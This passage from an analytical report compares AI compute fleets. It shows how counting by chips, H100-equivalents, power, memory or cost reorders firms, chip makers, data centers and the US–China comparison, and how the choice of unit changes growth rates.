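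Epoch AI also estimates sales by chip type. With its later spending data filling in the last months of 2025, these imply that Nvidia sold 8.63 million AI chips outside China from 2022 through 2025. Microsoft's count is then:

- Nvidia chips: 8.63 million × 21% × 1.045 = 1.89 million
- AMD chips: about 730,000 × 30% = 0.22 million
- Total: 2.11 million

Google's count is higher because of its own chips:

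- Nvidia chips: (4.70 million × 8% + 3.93 million × 9%) × 1.045 = 0.76 million
- TPUs: 6.03 million
- Total: 6.79 million

The table shows the results for all five firms, with ranks in brackets. The H100-equivalents are Epoch AI's totals, and the other columns are approximations. The method used for those approximations gives H100-equivalents within about 7% of Epoch AI's totals.

| Firm | Chips (millions) | H100e (millions) | Memory bandwidth (million terabytes per second) | TDP (gigawatts) | Chip cost (billions of dollars) |
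|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 6.8 (1) | 5.0 (1) | 14.3 (1) | 2.9 (1) | 47 (2) |
| Microsoft | 2.1 (3) | 3.5 (2) | 10.9 (2) | 1.9 (2) | 57 (1) |
| Amazon | 3.2 (2) | 2.5 (3) | 8.1 (3) | 1.4 (3) | 27 (4) |
| Meta | 1.4 (4) | 2.3 (4) | 7.8 (4) | 1.3 (4) | 36 (3) |
| Oracle | 0.6 (5) | 1.0 (5) | 3.4 (5) | 0.6 (5) | 17 (5) |

The bandwidth column is based on chipmakers' specifications, such as 1.6 TB/s for a TPU v6e and 2.9 TB/s for a Trainium2. Every H200 is counted as an H100. Amazon's figures for bandwidth, power and cost exclude about a million older Trainium1 and Inferentia chips, for which Epoch AI has no price or power rating.

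Ranking by 16-bit throughput would give the same order as ranking by H100-equivalents, because almost all of these chips count as about the same number of H100s at 16 bits as at 8.

Amazon has less computing power than Microsoft but more chips, because its average chip is only about half as powerful. Google's average chip is also less powerful. The TPU v5e, which has a fifth of the computing power of an H100, makes up 39% of Google's TPUs but only 12% of their total computing power.

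Ranking the five fleets by power gives the same order as ranking them by H100-equivalents, because they all have between about 540 and 600 watts of TDP per H100-equivalent. Each TPU or Trainium2 needs less power than an Nvidia chip, but it also does less arithmetic.

### Which places are secure

Google's lead in H100-equivalents looks secure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates its TPUs at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with an interval from 3.1 million to 4.5 million. Even at the low end of that interval, Google's TPUs and Nvidia chips together total about 4.3 million, well above the estimate for Microsoft.

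Google still ranks ahead of Microsoft when only chips in operation are counted. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google had about 4 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 if chips took three months to install. With the same delay, Microsoft would have had about 2.9 million.

The gap between Amazon and Meta is too small to rank them. One percentage point of Nvidia's 2025 sales equals about 90,000 H100-equivalents, so Meta would catch up with Amazon if its share that year was 15% instead of 13%. Meta's AMD purchases are also uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for Meta's share of AMD's 2025 sales is 30 to 60%. A correction to Amazon's number of Trainium2s changed its estimate by more than the gap, and without that correction Amazon would have been close to Microsoft.

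Amazon's second place by number of chips depends on the older Trainium1 and Inferentia chips, which Epoch AI labels "more speculative". Without them, Amazon is effectively tied with Microsoft, at 2.2 million chips to 2.1 million.

Oracle is last of the five in every unit, but CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, may be close behind it. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had about 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including chips that did not yet have power. The interval is narrow, from 811,000 to 866,000, because CoreWeave has disclosed its chip counts and power capacity, while Epoch AI has much less evidence about Oracle.

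Overlapping intervals don't always mean that two firms could swap places. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that each firm's interval includes uncertainty about Nvidia's total sales, and an error in that total would shift the estimates for all of Nvidia's customers in the same direction. If Nvidia sold 10% fewer chips than Epoch AI estimates, Microsoft and Meta would both have about 10% fewer Nvidia chips, and Microsoft would still be ahead. Less of this error cancels out when comparing Microsoft with Google, because most of Google's chips are TPUs.

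### Cost as a unit

Microsoft ranks first by cost because Epoch AI prices chips at what their owner pays. Microsoft pays Nvidia's selling price, which includes Nvidia's profit. Google designs its own TPUs and pays Broadcom to supply them, so the price covers production and Broadcom's margin, which is typically lower than Nvidia's. Epoch AI prices Amazon's Trainium chips the same way.

A GB300 costs about $43,000, or $17,000 per H100-equivalent, while a TPU v6e costs about $4,100, or $4,400 per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI acknowledges that this method makes TPUs and Trainiums look cheaper than they would probably be for an outside buyer.

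If every TPU and Trainium2 instead cost as much per H100-equivalent as a GB300, Google's fleet would be worth about $86 billion and would rank first. Amazon's would be worth about $38 billion, slightly more than Meta's $36 billion. Both changes of rank in the cost column therefore come from the pricing method. A much smaller markup on its TPUs, about 40%, would be enough to put Google first.

The cost column measures how much each firm has paid chip suppliers. The five firms account for about 54% of worldwide spending on the chips in Epoch AI's data, compared with 71% of the computing power, partly because Google and Amazon get many chips at cost.

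Total capital spending gives another order. Epoch AI reports that Amazon spent the most in 2025, followed by Microsoft with about $110 billion, Google with about $90 billion and Meta with $72 billion. Oracle spent about $35 billion in the four quarters through November. Amazon is fourth by chip cost but first by capital spending because its total includes warehouses as well as data centers.

Chips can also be a small part of what a data center costs. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Amazon's New Carlisle site at $35 billion. The site's roughly one million Trainium2s would account for only about $4 billion at Epoch AI's price of $4,000 each. The rest covers servers, networks, buildings and power equipment. New Carlisle would therefore look far smaller in a ranking of sites by chip cost than in one by capital cost.

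### Chip makers

The unit affects chip makers even more than their customers, because each maker's chips are less varied than large firms' fleets. The table uses Epoch AI's sales data for the third quarter of 2025, the latest quarter with a full breakdown by chip type, except for the Trainium2 count, which comes from Epoch AI's later, lower estimate.

| Maker | Chips | H100e | TDP (megawatts) | Cost (billions of dollars) |
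|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1,032,000 (1) | 2,373,000 (1) | 1,270 (1) | 39.5 (1) |
| Google | 781,000 (2) | 796,000 (2) | 326 (2) | 3.6 (3) |
| Amazon | 290,000 (3) | 191,000 (4) | 145 (3) | 1.2 (5) |
| Huawei | 200,000 (4) | 132,000 (5) | 125 (4) | 3.8 (2) |
| AMD | 114,000 (5) | 203,000 (3) | 108 (5) | 2.1 (4) |

Nvidia is first in every column, but it accounts for 43% of the chips, 64% of the H100-equivalents and 79% of the money. Any of these figures could correctly be called its "market share".

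The number format also affects the comparison. Nvidia's chips had three times the throughput of Google's at 8 bits and 7.5 times at 4 bits. The gap widened because Blackwell chips ran faster at 4 bits than at 8, while the TPUs of that time did not.

AMD sold the fewest chips of the five and ranked last by electrical power, but it ranked third by computing power because its chips were fast. The gap between AMD and Amazon was 6%, far less than the uncertainty. It was even smaller in the fourth quarter of 2025, for which Voronoi's *Ranked* lists AMD at 226,000 H100-equivalents and Amazon at 221,000. Before Epoch AI corrected its Trainium2 estimate, Amazon appeared far ahead of AMD, with 388,000 H100-equivalents in the third quarter.

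Huawei ranks last by H100-equivalents but second by cost. Epoch AI prices an Ascend 910C at $20,000, which is about $26,000 per H100-equivalent, or six times the figure for a TPU v6e. Google and Huawei are about 5% apart by cost, but Google's figure is what it pays a supplier, while Huawei's is what it charges customers. Their order by cost is therefore weak evidence of how much hardware either produced.

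Estimates are also more uncertain in some units than in others. Epoch AI's *Changelog* describes a January 2026 revision of its TPU model, which now assumes that Google switched to new generations sooner. The revision raised the estimated computing power of all TPUs by 36%, but the number of chips by only 5% and their total cost by 3%. Epoch AI starts from Broadcom's revenue, so the cost changes little when it revises its assumptions about which chips that revenue paid for. Estimating computing power requires knowing the mix of chips, which outsiders know least about.

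The shift to newer chips continued in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, about 65% more than in the second, and that their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. The average TPU shipped was therefore equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, up from about 2.1 in the second quarter.

An average of 2.5 suggests that some of the chips were more powerful than the TPU v7, although both totals are rounded. CRN reports that Broadcom began production shipments of a newer chip, the TPU 8i, that quarter.

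In Epoch AI's data, the number of TPUs rose only from 781,000 in the third quarter of 2025 to about 800,000 in the same quarter of 2026, but their computing power rose 2.5-fold.

### The largest data centers

According to Epoch AI, Meta's Prometheus site overtook New Carlisle in late May 2026 as the data center with the most compute, with 760,000 H100-equivalents to 690,000. New Carlisle still had a much larger power capacity.

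The table lists seven large sites at the end of that month and leaves out some others of similar size. The power figure for New Carlisle is Epoch AI's estimate. The other power figures are calculated from each site's computing power or known chips, assuming that Prometheus and Microsoft's two Fairwater sites use racks of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

| Data center | H100e | IT power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
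| Meta Prometheus | 760,000 (1) | about 650 (2) |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 690,000 (2) | 910 (1) |
| SpaceXAI Colossus 2 | 560,000 (3) | about 470 (3) |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 510,000 (4) | about 420 (4) |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 450,000 (5) | about 380 (5) |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 (6) | about 310 (7) |
| SpaceXAI Colossus 1 | 280,000 (7) | about 350 (6) |

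New Carlisle ranks higher by power because its Trainium2s provide less computing power per megawatt than Blackwell racks. Colossus 1 also moves up a place, in its case because most of its chips are older. State of AI Report's *Compute Index* lists 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s there.

At the end of 2025, the two Colossus sites each had about 280,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 1 used 230,000 chips and about 350 megawatts of IT power, while Colossus 2 used only 110,000 GB200s and about 230 megawatts. Colossus 1, the older site, was therefore about twice as large by number of chips and about 50% larger by power.

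The choice of unit also changes which data center ranked first over time. By H100-equivalents, New Carlisle took first place in June 2025, lost it to Fairwater Atlanta in October, regained it in December, lost it to Prometheus in February 2026, regained it in March and lost it again in May. By IT power, it probably stayed first the whole time. New Carlisle had about 400 megawatts when Fairwater Atlanta opened with roughly 310, and over 600 when Prometheus reached roughly 420.

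By autumn 2026, Colossus 2 led New Carlisle by 70% in H100-equivalents but by only about 16% in power capacity. State of AI Report cites a September 25 post by Elon Musk that gives Colossus 2 a total of 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s. Those chips amount to 1.39 million H100-equivalents and about 1.2 gigawatts of IT power. In October, New Carlisle had 818,000 H100-equivalents and 1.037 gigawatts.

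Which site leads by power also depends on whether all of those chips were running. Epoch AI had earlier forecast 1.1 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2 in July. With that many, Colossus 2 would need about 960 megawatts, slightly less than New Carlisle, but would still have about a third more compute.

A wrong label can change a site's rank as easily as a change of unit can. In its estimate of CoreWeave's fleet, Epoch AI gives Abilene's IT power as 590 megawatts at a time when the site had about 510,000 H100-equivalents. This figure is almost certainly facility power, since four buildings at 147 megawatts each come to 588. If it were entered in the table as IT power, Abilene would move ahead of Colossus 2.

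### How large a lead has to be

Changing the unit often reorders fleets that are close in size but usually preserves large leads. As with the three example fleets, a lead survives if it exceeds the difference in how the two fleets convert from one unit to the other. Google has about 1.4 times as many H100-equivalents as Microsoft, but Microsoft paid about 1.7 times as much per H100-equivalent, so Microsoft leads by cost.

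Among the five large firms, the number of chips per H100-equivalent varies more than any other ratio between units, by a factor of about 2.3. A firm with more than 2.3 times as many H100-equivalents as another would therefore lead it in every column of the first table. A lead of about 10% is enough for two firms to rank in the same order by H100-equivalents and by TDP.

A chip maker needs a much larger lead in computing power to rank ahead in every unit when cost is one of them. In the third quarter of 2025, Google's TPUs had six times the computing power of Huawei's chips, but Huawei's chips cost slightly more in total.

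## How the unit changes the comparison of countries

Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI sites in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, puts it at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives SpaceX's site in Tennessee 1.112 million H100-equivalents and 946 megawatts. Horinger therefore has 7% of Colossus 2's computing power but 18% of its IT power:

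- Computing power: 81,000 ÷ 1,112,000 = 7.3%
- IT power: 170 ÷ 946 = 18.0%

The two percentages differ because Horinger's chips provide less compute per unit of power. Horinger has 476 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while Colossus 2 has 1,175, about 2.5 times as many. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Horinger runs about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, each worth about 0.76 H100s, and 8,000 older 910Bs. Colossus 2 has about 440,000 of Nvidia's GB200s and GB300s, each worth 2.53 H100s. A 910C at Horinger needs about three-quarters as much power as one of these Nvidia chips but has less than a third of the peak throughput.

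Other units give other shares. The memory row assumes that a 910B has half the memory of a 910C.

| Unit | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Horinger's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 112,000 | 440,000 | 26% |
| IT power (megawatts) | 170 | 946 | 18% |
| Memory (thousands of terabytes) | 14 | 116 | 12% |
| H100-equivalents, 8-bit | 81,000 | 1,112,000 | 7% |
| H100-equivalents, 4-bit | 81,000 | 3,060,000 | 3% |

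Epoch AI also lists capital costs of $6.4 billion and $35.8 billion, which again makes Horinger 18% as large. Both figures work out to about $38 million per megawatt, so Epoch AI appears to have calculated cost from power, and the cost ratio isn't independent evidence.

Both sites' figures were current in Epoch AI's database on November 6, 2026, but they relied on evidence from August for Horinger and June for Colossus 2. The dates matter because both sites grow in large steps. In mid-June, Horinger had 41,000 H100-equivalents and 87 megawatts, or 4% and 9% of Colossus 2's totals. By November 30, Epoch AI had raised its figures for Colossus 2 to 1.475 million H100-equivalents and 1,246 megawatts, which lowers Horinger's shares to 5.5% and 13.6%.

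Horinger's power figure also depends on which buildings and racks one counts. Cottier and Bye's model of the cooling equipment gives 286 megawatts for four buildings. Epoch AI multiplies this by the area's reported rack occupancy of about 76%, which gives about 216 megawatts. One of the four buildings, with 46 megawatts, was not yet running. Using the full 286 megawatts would make Horinger look 30% as large as Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts.

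Horinger's computing power is even less certain, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or 3 to 13% of Colossus 2. Outsiders have to infer the type of chip from Huawei's sales. *AI data centers updates* reports that Epoch AI changed its assumptions about the chips at another Huawei site, in Wuhu. Its estimate of the site's power barely changed, from 199 to 197 megawatts, but its estimate of the computing power fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents. By these estimates, Wuhu now has 16% more power than Horinger but 35% less computing power.

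### The United States and China

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarizes a comparison of countries based on customs records and Chinese production data. Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. A Taiwanese news report on the estimate, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), adds that the US share reached 78% in the first half of 2026.

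China's share is about 18% by number of chips but about 10% by computing power, so the average chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere: (10 ÷ 18) ÷ (90 ÷ 82) = 0.51.

China's share also depends on which chips count as Chinese, even when the unit stays the same. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The table compares these with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates chip makers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The first row is Epoch AI's own estimate.

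| Chips included | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese companies bought, without smuggling | just over 1 million | just over 5% |
| All legal imports and domestic chips | 1.36 million | 7% |
| The same, plus smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9% |
| The same, plus chips rented abroad | 2.84 million | 14% |

The last two rows are the least certain. ChinaTalk's median estimate for smuggling is 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's estimate is 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's computing power. ChinaTalk's interval for the overall total is 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on the computing power required to train and run China's AI models, also came to about 2.8 million.

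Most of the chips that Chinese developers rent are in Southeast Asia. A count of the compute available to these developers should include them, but in a count by location they fall under countries such as Malaysia.

#### Memory bandwidth and power

China's total depends unusually heavily on which chip attribute is measured, because it bought so many of Nvidia's H20 chips, which have slow arithmetic but fast memory. ChinaTalk counts about 1.5 million of them, three-quarters of the country's legally imported AI chips. Measured by 8-bit arithmetic speed, they amount to 224,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.6% of the combined total of the five largest US owners. Their memory bandwidth is about 6 million terabytes per second, which is 13% of the five owners' total.

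Chip counts also give a rough national figure for power. Besides the H20s, ChinaTalk counts 319,000 A100s and A800s, 116,000 H800s, 650,000 Huawei Ascend 910Cs and 600,000 910Bs. The A800 and H800 are versions of the A100 and H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links. The Huawei counts look reasonable, since SemiAnalysis's production figures for 2024 and 2025 total only 5% more.

Together, these chips would need about 3.6 gigawatts of IT power, based on the power per chip of an ordinary A100 or H100 server, Horinger's figure of 1.57 kilowatts for each 910C, and half that for each 910B. The H20s account for 1.7 gigawatts, assuming that the other components of an H20 server draw as much power as those in an H100 server. With Epoch AI's usual overhead for servers and networks instead, the H20s need only 1.0 gigawatt and the total falls to 3.0 gigawatts. China's share of the world's roughly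 21 gigawatts at the end of 2025 would therefore be 14 to 17%, although the same chips provide less than 6% of the world's H100-equivalents.

The next table compares the two countries in each unit. The US figures for chips and power are based on the assumption that the average chip in the US resembles the average chip outside China. According to the report by 何, Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the US held about 75% of the world's frontier AI computing power at the end of 2025, or 15 million H100-equivalents.

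| Unit | United States | China | US ÷ China | Date | Coverage in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100e, 8-bit | 72% of world | about 10% | 7 | Since 2022 | Imported and domestic chips |
| Number of chips | about 66% of world | about 18% | 3.6 | Since 2022 | Imported and domestic chips |
| H100e, 8-bit | 15 million | 1.14 million | 13 | End of 2025 | Legally sold Nvidia chips and Huawei chips |
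| IT power | about 14 gigawatts | 3.0–3.6 gigawatts | 4–5 | End of 2025 | Legally sold Nvidia chips and Huawei chips |
| ExaFLOP/s, 16-bit | about 14,800 | 1,590 | 9 | End of 2025 | Official "intelligent computing" total |

The US leads in every row, by a factor ranging from less than 4 to 13. Differences in what the rows cover explain part of that range. But the third and fourth rows cover the same Chinese chips, and in those rows the US lead is about three times as large when measured by computing power as when measured by electrical power.

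A 2025 study of AI supercomputers by Pilz and colleagues also put the US far ahead, with about 75% of the total performance in its dataset, compared with about 15% for China. Epoch AI's newer figure for China is 10%. The study used 16-bit ratings, but that probably explains little of the difference, because most chips count for about the same number of H100s at 16 bits as at 8. The dataset's coverage is a more likely cause. It included only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, so each country's share depended on which of its clusters the researchers could find.

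### China's official exaFLOP/s

China's government publishes a national total for "intelligent computing", while the US has no official equivalent. In April 2026, Zhang Yunming, a vice minister of industry and information technology, put the total at 1,882 exaFLOP/s at the end of March, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). In October, Xie Cun, a department head at the same ministry, put it at 2,592 exaFLOP/s at the end of September, 146% more than a year earlier. In *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*, 周 and 赵 (2026) explain that the unit measures floating-point operations per second but don't specify the number format.

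The format changes the conversion by a factor of two:

- If the September total is 16-bit: 2,592 exaFLOP/s ÷ 989.5 teraFLOP/s = 2.62 million H100-equivalents
- If it is 8-bit: 2,592 exaFLOP/s ÷ 1,979 teraFLOP/s = 1.31 million H100-equivalents

The 16-bit reading is probably right. CGTN labels the March total "FP16", and the total for the end of 2025 also fits that reading better. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports that China's National Data Administration put the end-of-2025 total at 1,590 exaFLOP/s. At 16 bits, that is 1.61 million H100-equivalents, which is between ChinaTalk's totals for chips in China with and without smuggling. At 8 bits, it is 0.80 million, well below the 1.36 million from legal imports and domestic chips alone. The 8-bit figure could be correct only if many of those chips were not installed or the government did not count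 them.

A regional figure supports the same conclusion. Inner Mongolia had 363,000 petaFLOP/s by August 2026, according to People's Daily's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026). That is 367,000 H100-equivalents if the figure is for 16-bit computation, or 183,000 if it is for 8-bit. The Horinger site has 81,000, and Cottier and Bye think that a site in Ulanqab, in the same region, probably matches or slightly exceeds it. If both were running by August, they would have about 44% of the region's computing power under the 16-bit reading and almost 90% under the 8-bit reading. The 8-bit share seems too high, because several of China's biggest technology companies are building in the region.

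Even if the 16-bit label is correct, the total may include sparse ratings, in which case the conversion would have to be halved. A national infrastructure total also presumably excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so the official figure and ChinaTalk's 2.8 million cover different sets of chips.

"Intelligent computing" is only one part of China's official computing total. In its 2023 *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, the ministry MIIT uses the term for computing optimized for AI, as distinct from supercomputing. An earlier Chinese white paper, translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, also separates it from "basic" computing power. Quoting the official total as AI capacity would therefore count ordinary servers.

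#### A change in the series

Older official figures appear to use a different number format. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) cites the ministry's total of 280 exaFLOP/s for all computing at the end of 2024, including 90 exaFLOP/s for intelligent computing. Xie's growth rate implies 1,054 exaFLOP/s for intelligent computing at the end of September 2025, almost twelve times the figure from nine months earlier.

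New chips can't explain most of that jump. The A100s, A800s and H800s that China bought legally before late 2023 add up to about 215 exaFLOP/s at 16 bits, more than twice the official 90. The older series probably counted 32-bit operations, which these chips perform much more slowly. Hanso (2025) gives China's national target for 2025 as 300 exaFLOP/s at 32 bits, which fits the previous year's total of 280.

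The number format also affects measured progress toward future targets. TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) reports the ministry's new target, which equals 9.9 million H100-equivalents if measured at 16 bits and 5.0 million if measured at 8. If September's total of 2,592 EFLOPS is a 16-bit figure and the ministry switched to 8-bit figures, the total would rise to about 5,200 EFLOPS, more than half the target, with no new chips.

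#### Two misleading comparisons

Epoch AI lists Colossus 2, an American data center, at 2.2 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations per second, or 2,200 exaFLOP/s. That is 85% of the official 2,592 exaFLOP/s for China's entire AI infrastructure, but China's figure is for 16-bit operations. At 16 bits, Colossus 2 has 1,100 exaFLOP/s, or 42% of China's total, which is still a remarkable share for one site.

The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compares the official figure of 1,882 exaFLOP/s with China's total in the TOP500, which measures 64-bit performance. The resulting ratio of over 6,000 is weak evidence of hidden computing power, because it divides peak AI ratings by benchmark scores from the few machines that Chinese operators had entered. The ratio fell to about 750 in June, when a single machine, LineShine, entered the list with 2.2 exaFLOP/s.

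### Huawei's chips and Huawei's systems

Analysts disagree about whether single-chip figures fairly measure China's position. Those who think they do point to the wide gap between Huawei's 910C and Nvidia's GB300, as the 910C has only 30% of the GB300's 8-bit throughput. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, estimates that Huawei's chip output had 5% of the total computing power of Nvidia's in 2025, and that this share will fall to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Epoch AI estimates under 4% for 2026 and expects about 1% by 2028 if Huawei has no access to foreign memory.

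Memory is Huawei's main bottleneck. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026. That gap should narrow to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese production grows, but Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte will grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output in 2028.

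Liao argues in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment* that Huawei should be judged by its systems, because China doesn't need each chip to match Nvidia's if Huawei can combine many of them through optical links, shared memory and better software. China's computing vendors have moved in this direction. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) reports that almost every major vendor at a July conference in Shanghai showed a "supernode", a large group of closely linked chips.

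Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend 910C chips, shows how the comparison changes when the unit is a whole system. Tom's Hardware gives power figures for the CloudMatrix and Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, and a reader's comment on ChinaTalk gives the CloudMatrix's throughput and memory.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Huawei ÷ Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Peak at 16 bits (petaFLOP/s) | about 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
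| Memory (terabytes) | 49.2 | 13.8 | 3.6 |
| Power (kilowatts) | 559 | 145 | 3.9 |

Huawei's system leads in throughput and memory because it contains over five times as many chips. This helps with models that need more memory than one Nvidia rack can provide, because the chips can exchange results over fast links, an advantage that H100-equivalents don't capture. But per-system figures are a poor way to compare countries, because a country's total depends on how many systems it can build. All 907,000 Ascend 910Cs that Huawei had sold by March 2026 would fill about 2,400 CloudMatrix systems. Those chips amount to about 690,000 H100-equivalents, less than a third of what Nvidia sold in the third quarter of 2025 alone.

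A count of chips in a cluster is even less informative. China Daily describes the Dawning 8000, a new Chinese system, as a 100,000-card supercluster. It would have 76,000 H100-equivalents if the cards were 910Cs, but only about 17,000 if they were like the chips ChinaTalk counts for the Chinese designer Hygon.

#### Whether cheap electricity closes the gap

SemiAnalysis argues that a design like the CloudMatrix makes sense for a country with plenty of electricity. Since 2011, China has added generating capacity equal to that of the entire US grid, while American data centers often have to wait for grid connections. Nvidia's rack delivers about 2.3 times as much computing power per watt as the CloudMatrix, according to Tom's Hardware, but Chinese customers can't legally buy it, and electricity prices in the region have fallen by nearly 40% in three years.

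Matching Colossus 2's 1.112 million H100-equivalents at Horinger's efficiency would take about 2.3 gigawatts of IT power instead of 946 megawatts. China could probably supply that much power, but it would also need about 1.46 million Ascend 910Cs, and Huawei had sold only 907,000 to all its customers by March 2026. Electricity makes weak chips more practical to use, but for now the shortage of chips seems to be the tighter limit. Comparing countries by megawatts therefore overstates China's position more than comparing them by H100-equivalents understates it, at least for training.

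Epoch AI noted in 2025 that China's domestic chip supply was fragmented across AI developers and suffered from defects, both of which make large training runs harder. A national total in any unit adds all the chips together as if one developer could use them all.

Peak throughput doesn't measure how much work each side's chips do in practice. Cunningham estimated that a GB300 does eight to ten times as much training work as a recent Ascend chip, which would put Horinger at about 3% of Colossus 2. The published training runs described earlier suggest a ratio of less than two, which would put Horinger at about 14%. The H100-equivalent figure of 7% lies between these estimates, and the evidence isn't good enough to narrow the range much.

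Software could raise or lower the useful output of Chinese chips. The same ChinaTalk reader argues that Chinese developers are redesigning their models around the Ascend's limited memory bandwidth, and notes that DeepSeek supported the chip from the day it released its V4 model. Better-adapted models would raise that output without changing China's total in H100-equivalents, exaFLOP/s or megawatts.

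Huawei's next chip will widen the gap between power capacity and 8-bit compute. Epoch AI expects a new Horinger building with about 76,000 Ascend 950s to open in early 2028. It would add 135 megawatts but 37,000 H100-equivalents, or 274 per megawatt, compared with 476 for the buildings already running. If its compute were counted at 4 bits, where the 950 is twice as fast, the same building would add about 76,000 H100-equivalents.

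### Countries that rank higher on planned gigawatts

The United Arab Emirates can look like a leading AI country or a minor one, depending on whether planned capacity counts. In May 2025, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 announced a one-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi, on a campus planned for five gigawatts. They expected the first 200 megawatts, about the capacity of Huawei's Wuhu site, to open in 2026.

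If the five gigawatts refer to the whole campus's facility power, the campus would have 3.6 to 4.2 gigawatts of IT power. That would equal or exceed the estimate above for all the Huawei and legally sold Nvidia chips in China at the end of 2025. If it were filled with GB300 racks, the campus would have over 4 million H100-equivalents, more than ChinaTalk's central estimate for all the compute Chinese developers can use. If only operating capacity were counted, the Emirates would be far behind China.

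Chinese projects can rise in the rankings in the same way. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) describes the Envision Galaxy campus in Ulanqab, which has a planned capacity of two gigawatts, as the world's largest single AI computing facility. Epoch AI puts its operating capacity in November 2026 at 118 megawatts, about 6% of the planned power, and 48,000 H100-equivalents. If the two gigawatts are IT power, Envision would rank second among the planned sites in Epoch AI's data, behind Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin. If they are facility power and the peak PUE is 1.4, the site would have only 1.43 gigawatts of IT power and would fall out of the top five.

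Worldwide lists of planned data centers have gaps that can determine a country's rank. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) finds that North America accounted for 80% of the power in 2025 proposals, but it tracks publicly announced projects, so it may undercount less open countries. A Federal Reserve (2026) chart of planned AI clusters through 2030 omits China because too little information exists about its plans. The chart also includes some projects with no planned completion year in the 2030 total, which favors countries with large but vague announcements.

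## How the unit changes the measured rate of growth

In the third quarter of 2025, sales of Nvidia and Google AI chips were 12% higher than a year earlier by number of chips, but three times as high by 8-bit computing power. Both growth rates are correct, because the average chip had become 2.8 times as powerful. Growth in compute is always the product of two such factors, and there is more than one way to choose them:

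Growth in compute = growth in number of chips × growth in compute per chip

Growth in compute = growth in power × growth in compute per watt

Pilz and colleagues measured these factors for the leading AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. The number of chips per system and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year, so total performance grew about 2.5-fold a year. Power requirements doubled each year, according to Epoch AI's summary of the study, so compute per watt grew about 1.25-fold a year. Hardware costs also doubled each year, so compute per dollar grew at the same rate.

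Small differences in annual growth compound into large ones. Over six years, performance growing 2.5-fold a year would increase 244-fold and power growing 2-fold a year would increase 64-fold, while the number of chips would increase 17-fold.

Many sources give a doubling time instead of an annual growth factor. The conversion is:

Doubling time in months = 12 × log 2 ÷ log (annual growth factor)

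By this formula, performance doubled every 9 months, power every 12 and the number of chips every 18.

### The same sales in five units

Epoch AI's quarterly sales data, published in January 2026, allow the same comparison for chip sales. The table covers only Nvidia and Google chips, because the data for AMD, Huawei and Amazon start in 2024 and including them would make growth look faster than it was. The 4-bit row uses the ratings for Nvidia's 72-chip racks and counts chips without a 4-bit format at their 8-bit speed.

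| Unit | Q3 2023 | Q3 2024 | Q3 2025 | Growth to 2024 | Growth to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 660,000 | 1.62 million | 1.81 million | 2.5× | 1.1× |
| Chip cost (billions of dollars) | 9.9 | 25.2 | 43.1 | 2.5× | 1.7× |
| TDP (megawatts) | 315 | 846 | 1,596 | 2.7× | 1.9× |
| H100e, 8-bit | 394,000 | 1.02 million | 3.17 million | 2.6× | 3.1× |
| H100e, 4-bit | 420,000 | 1.02 million | 6.78 million | 2.4× | 6.7× |

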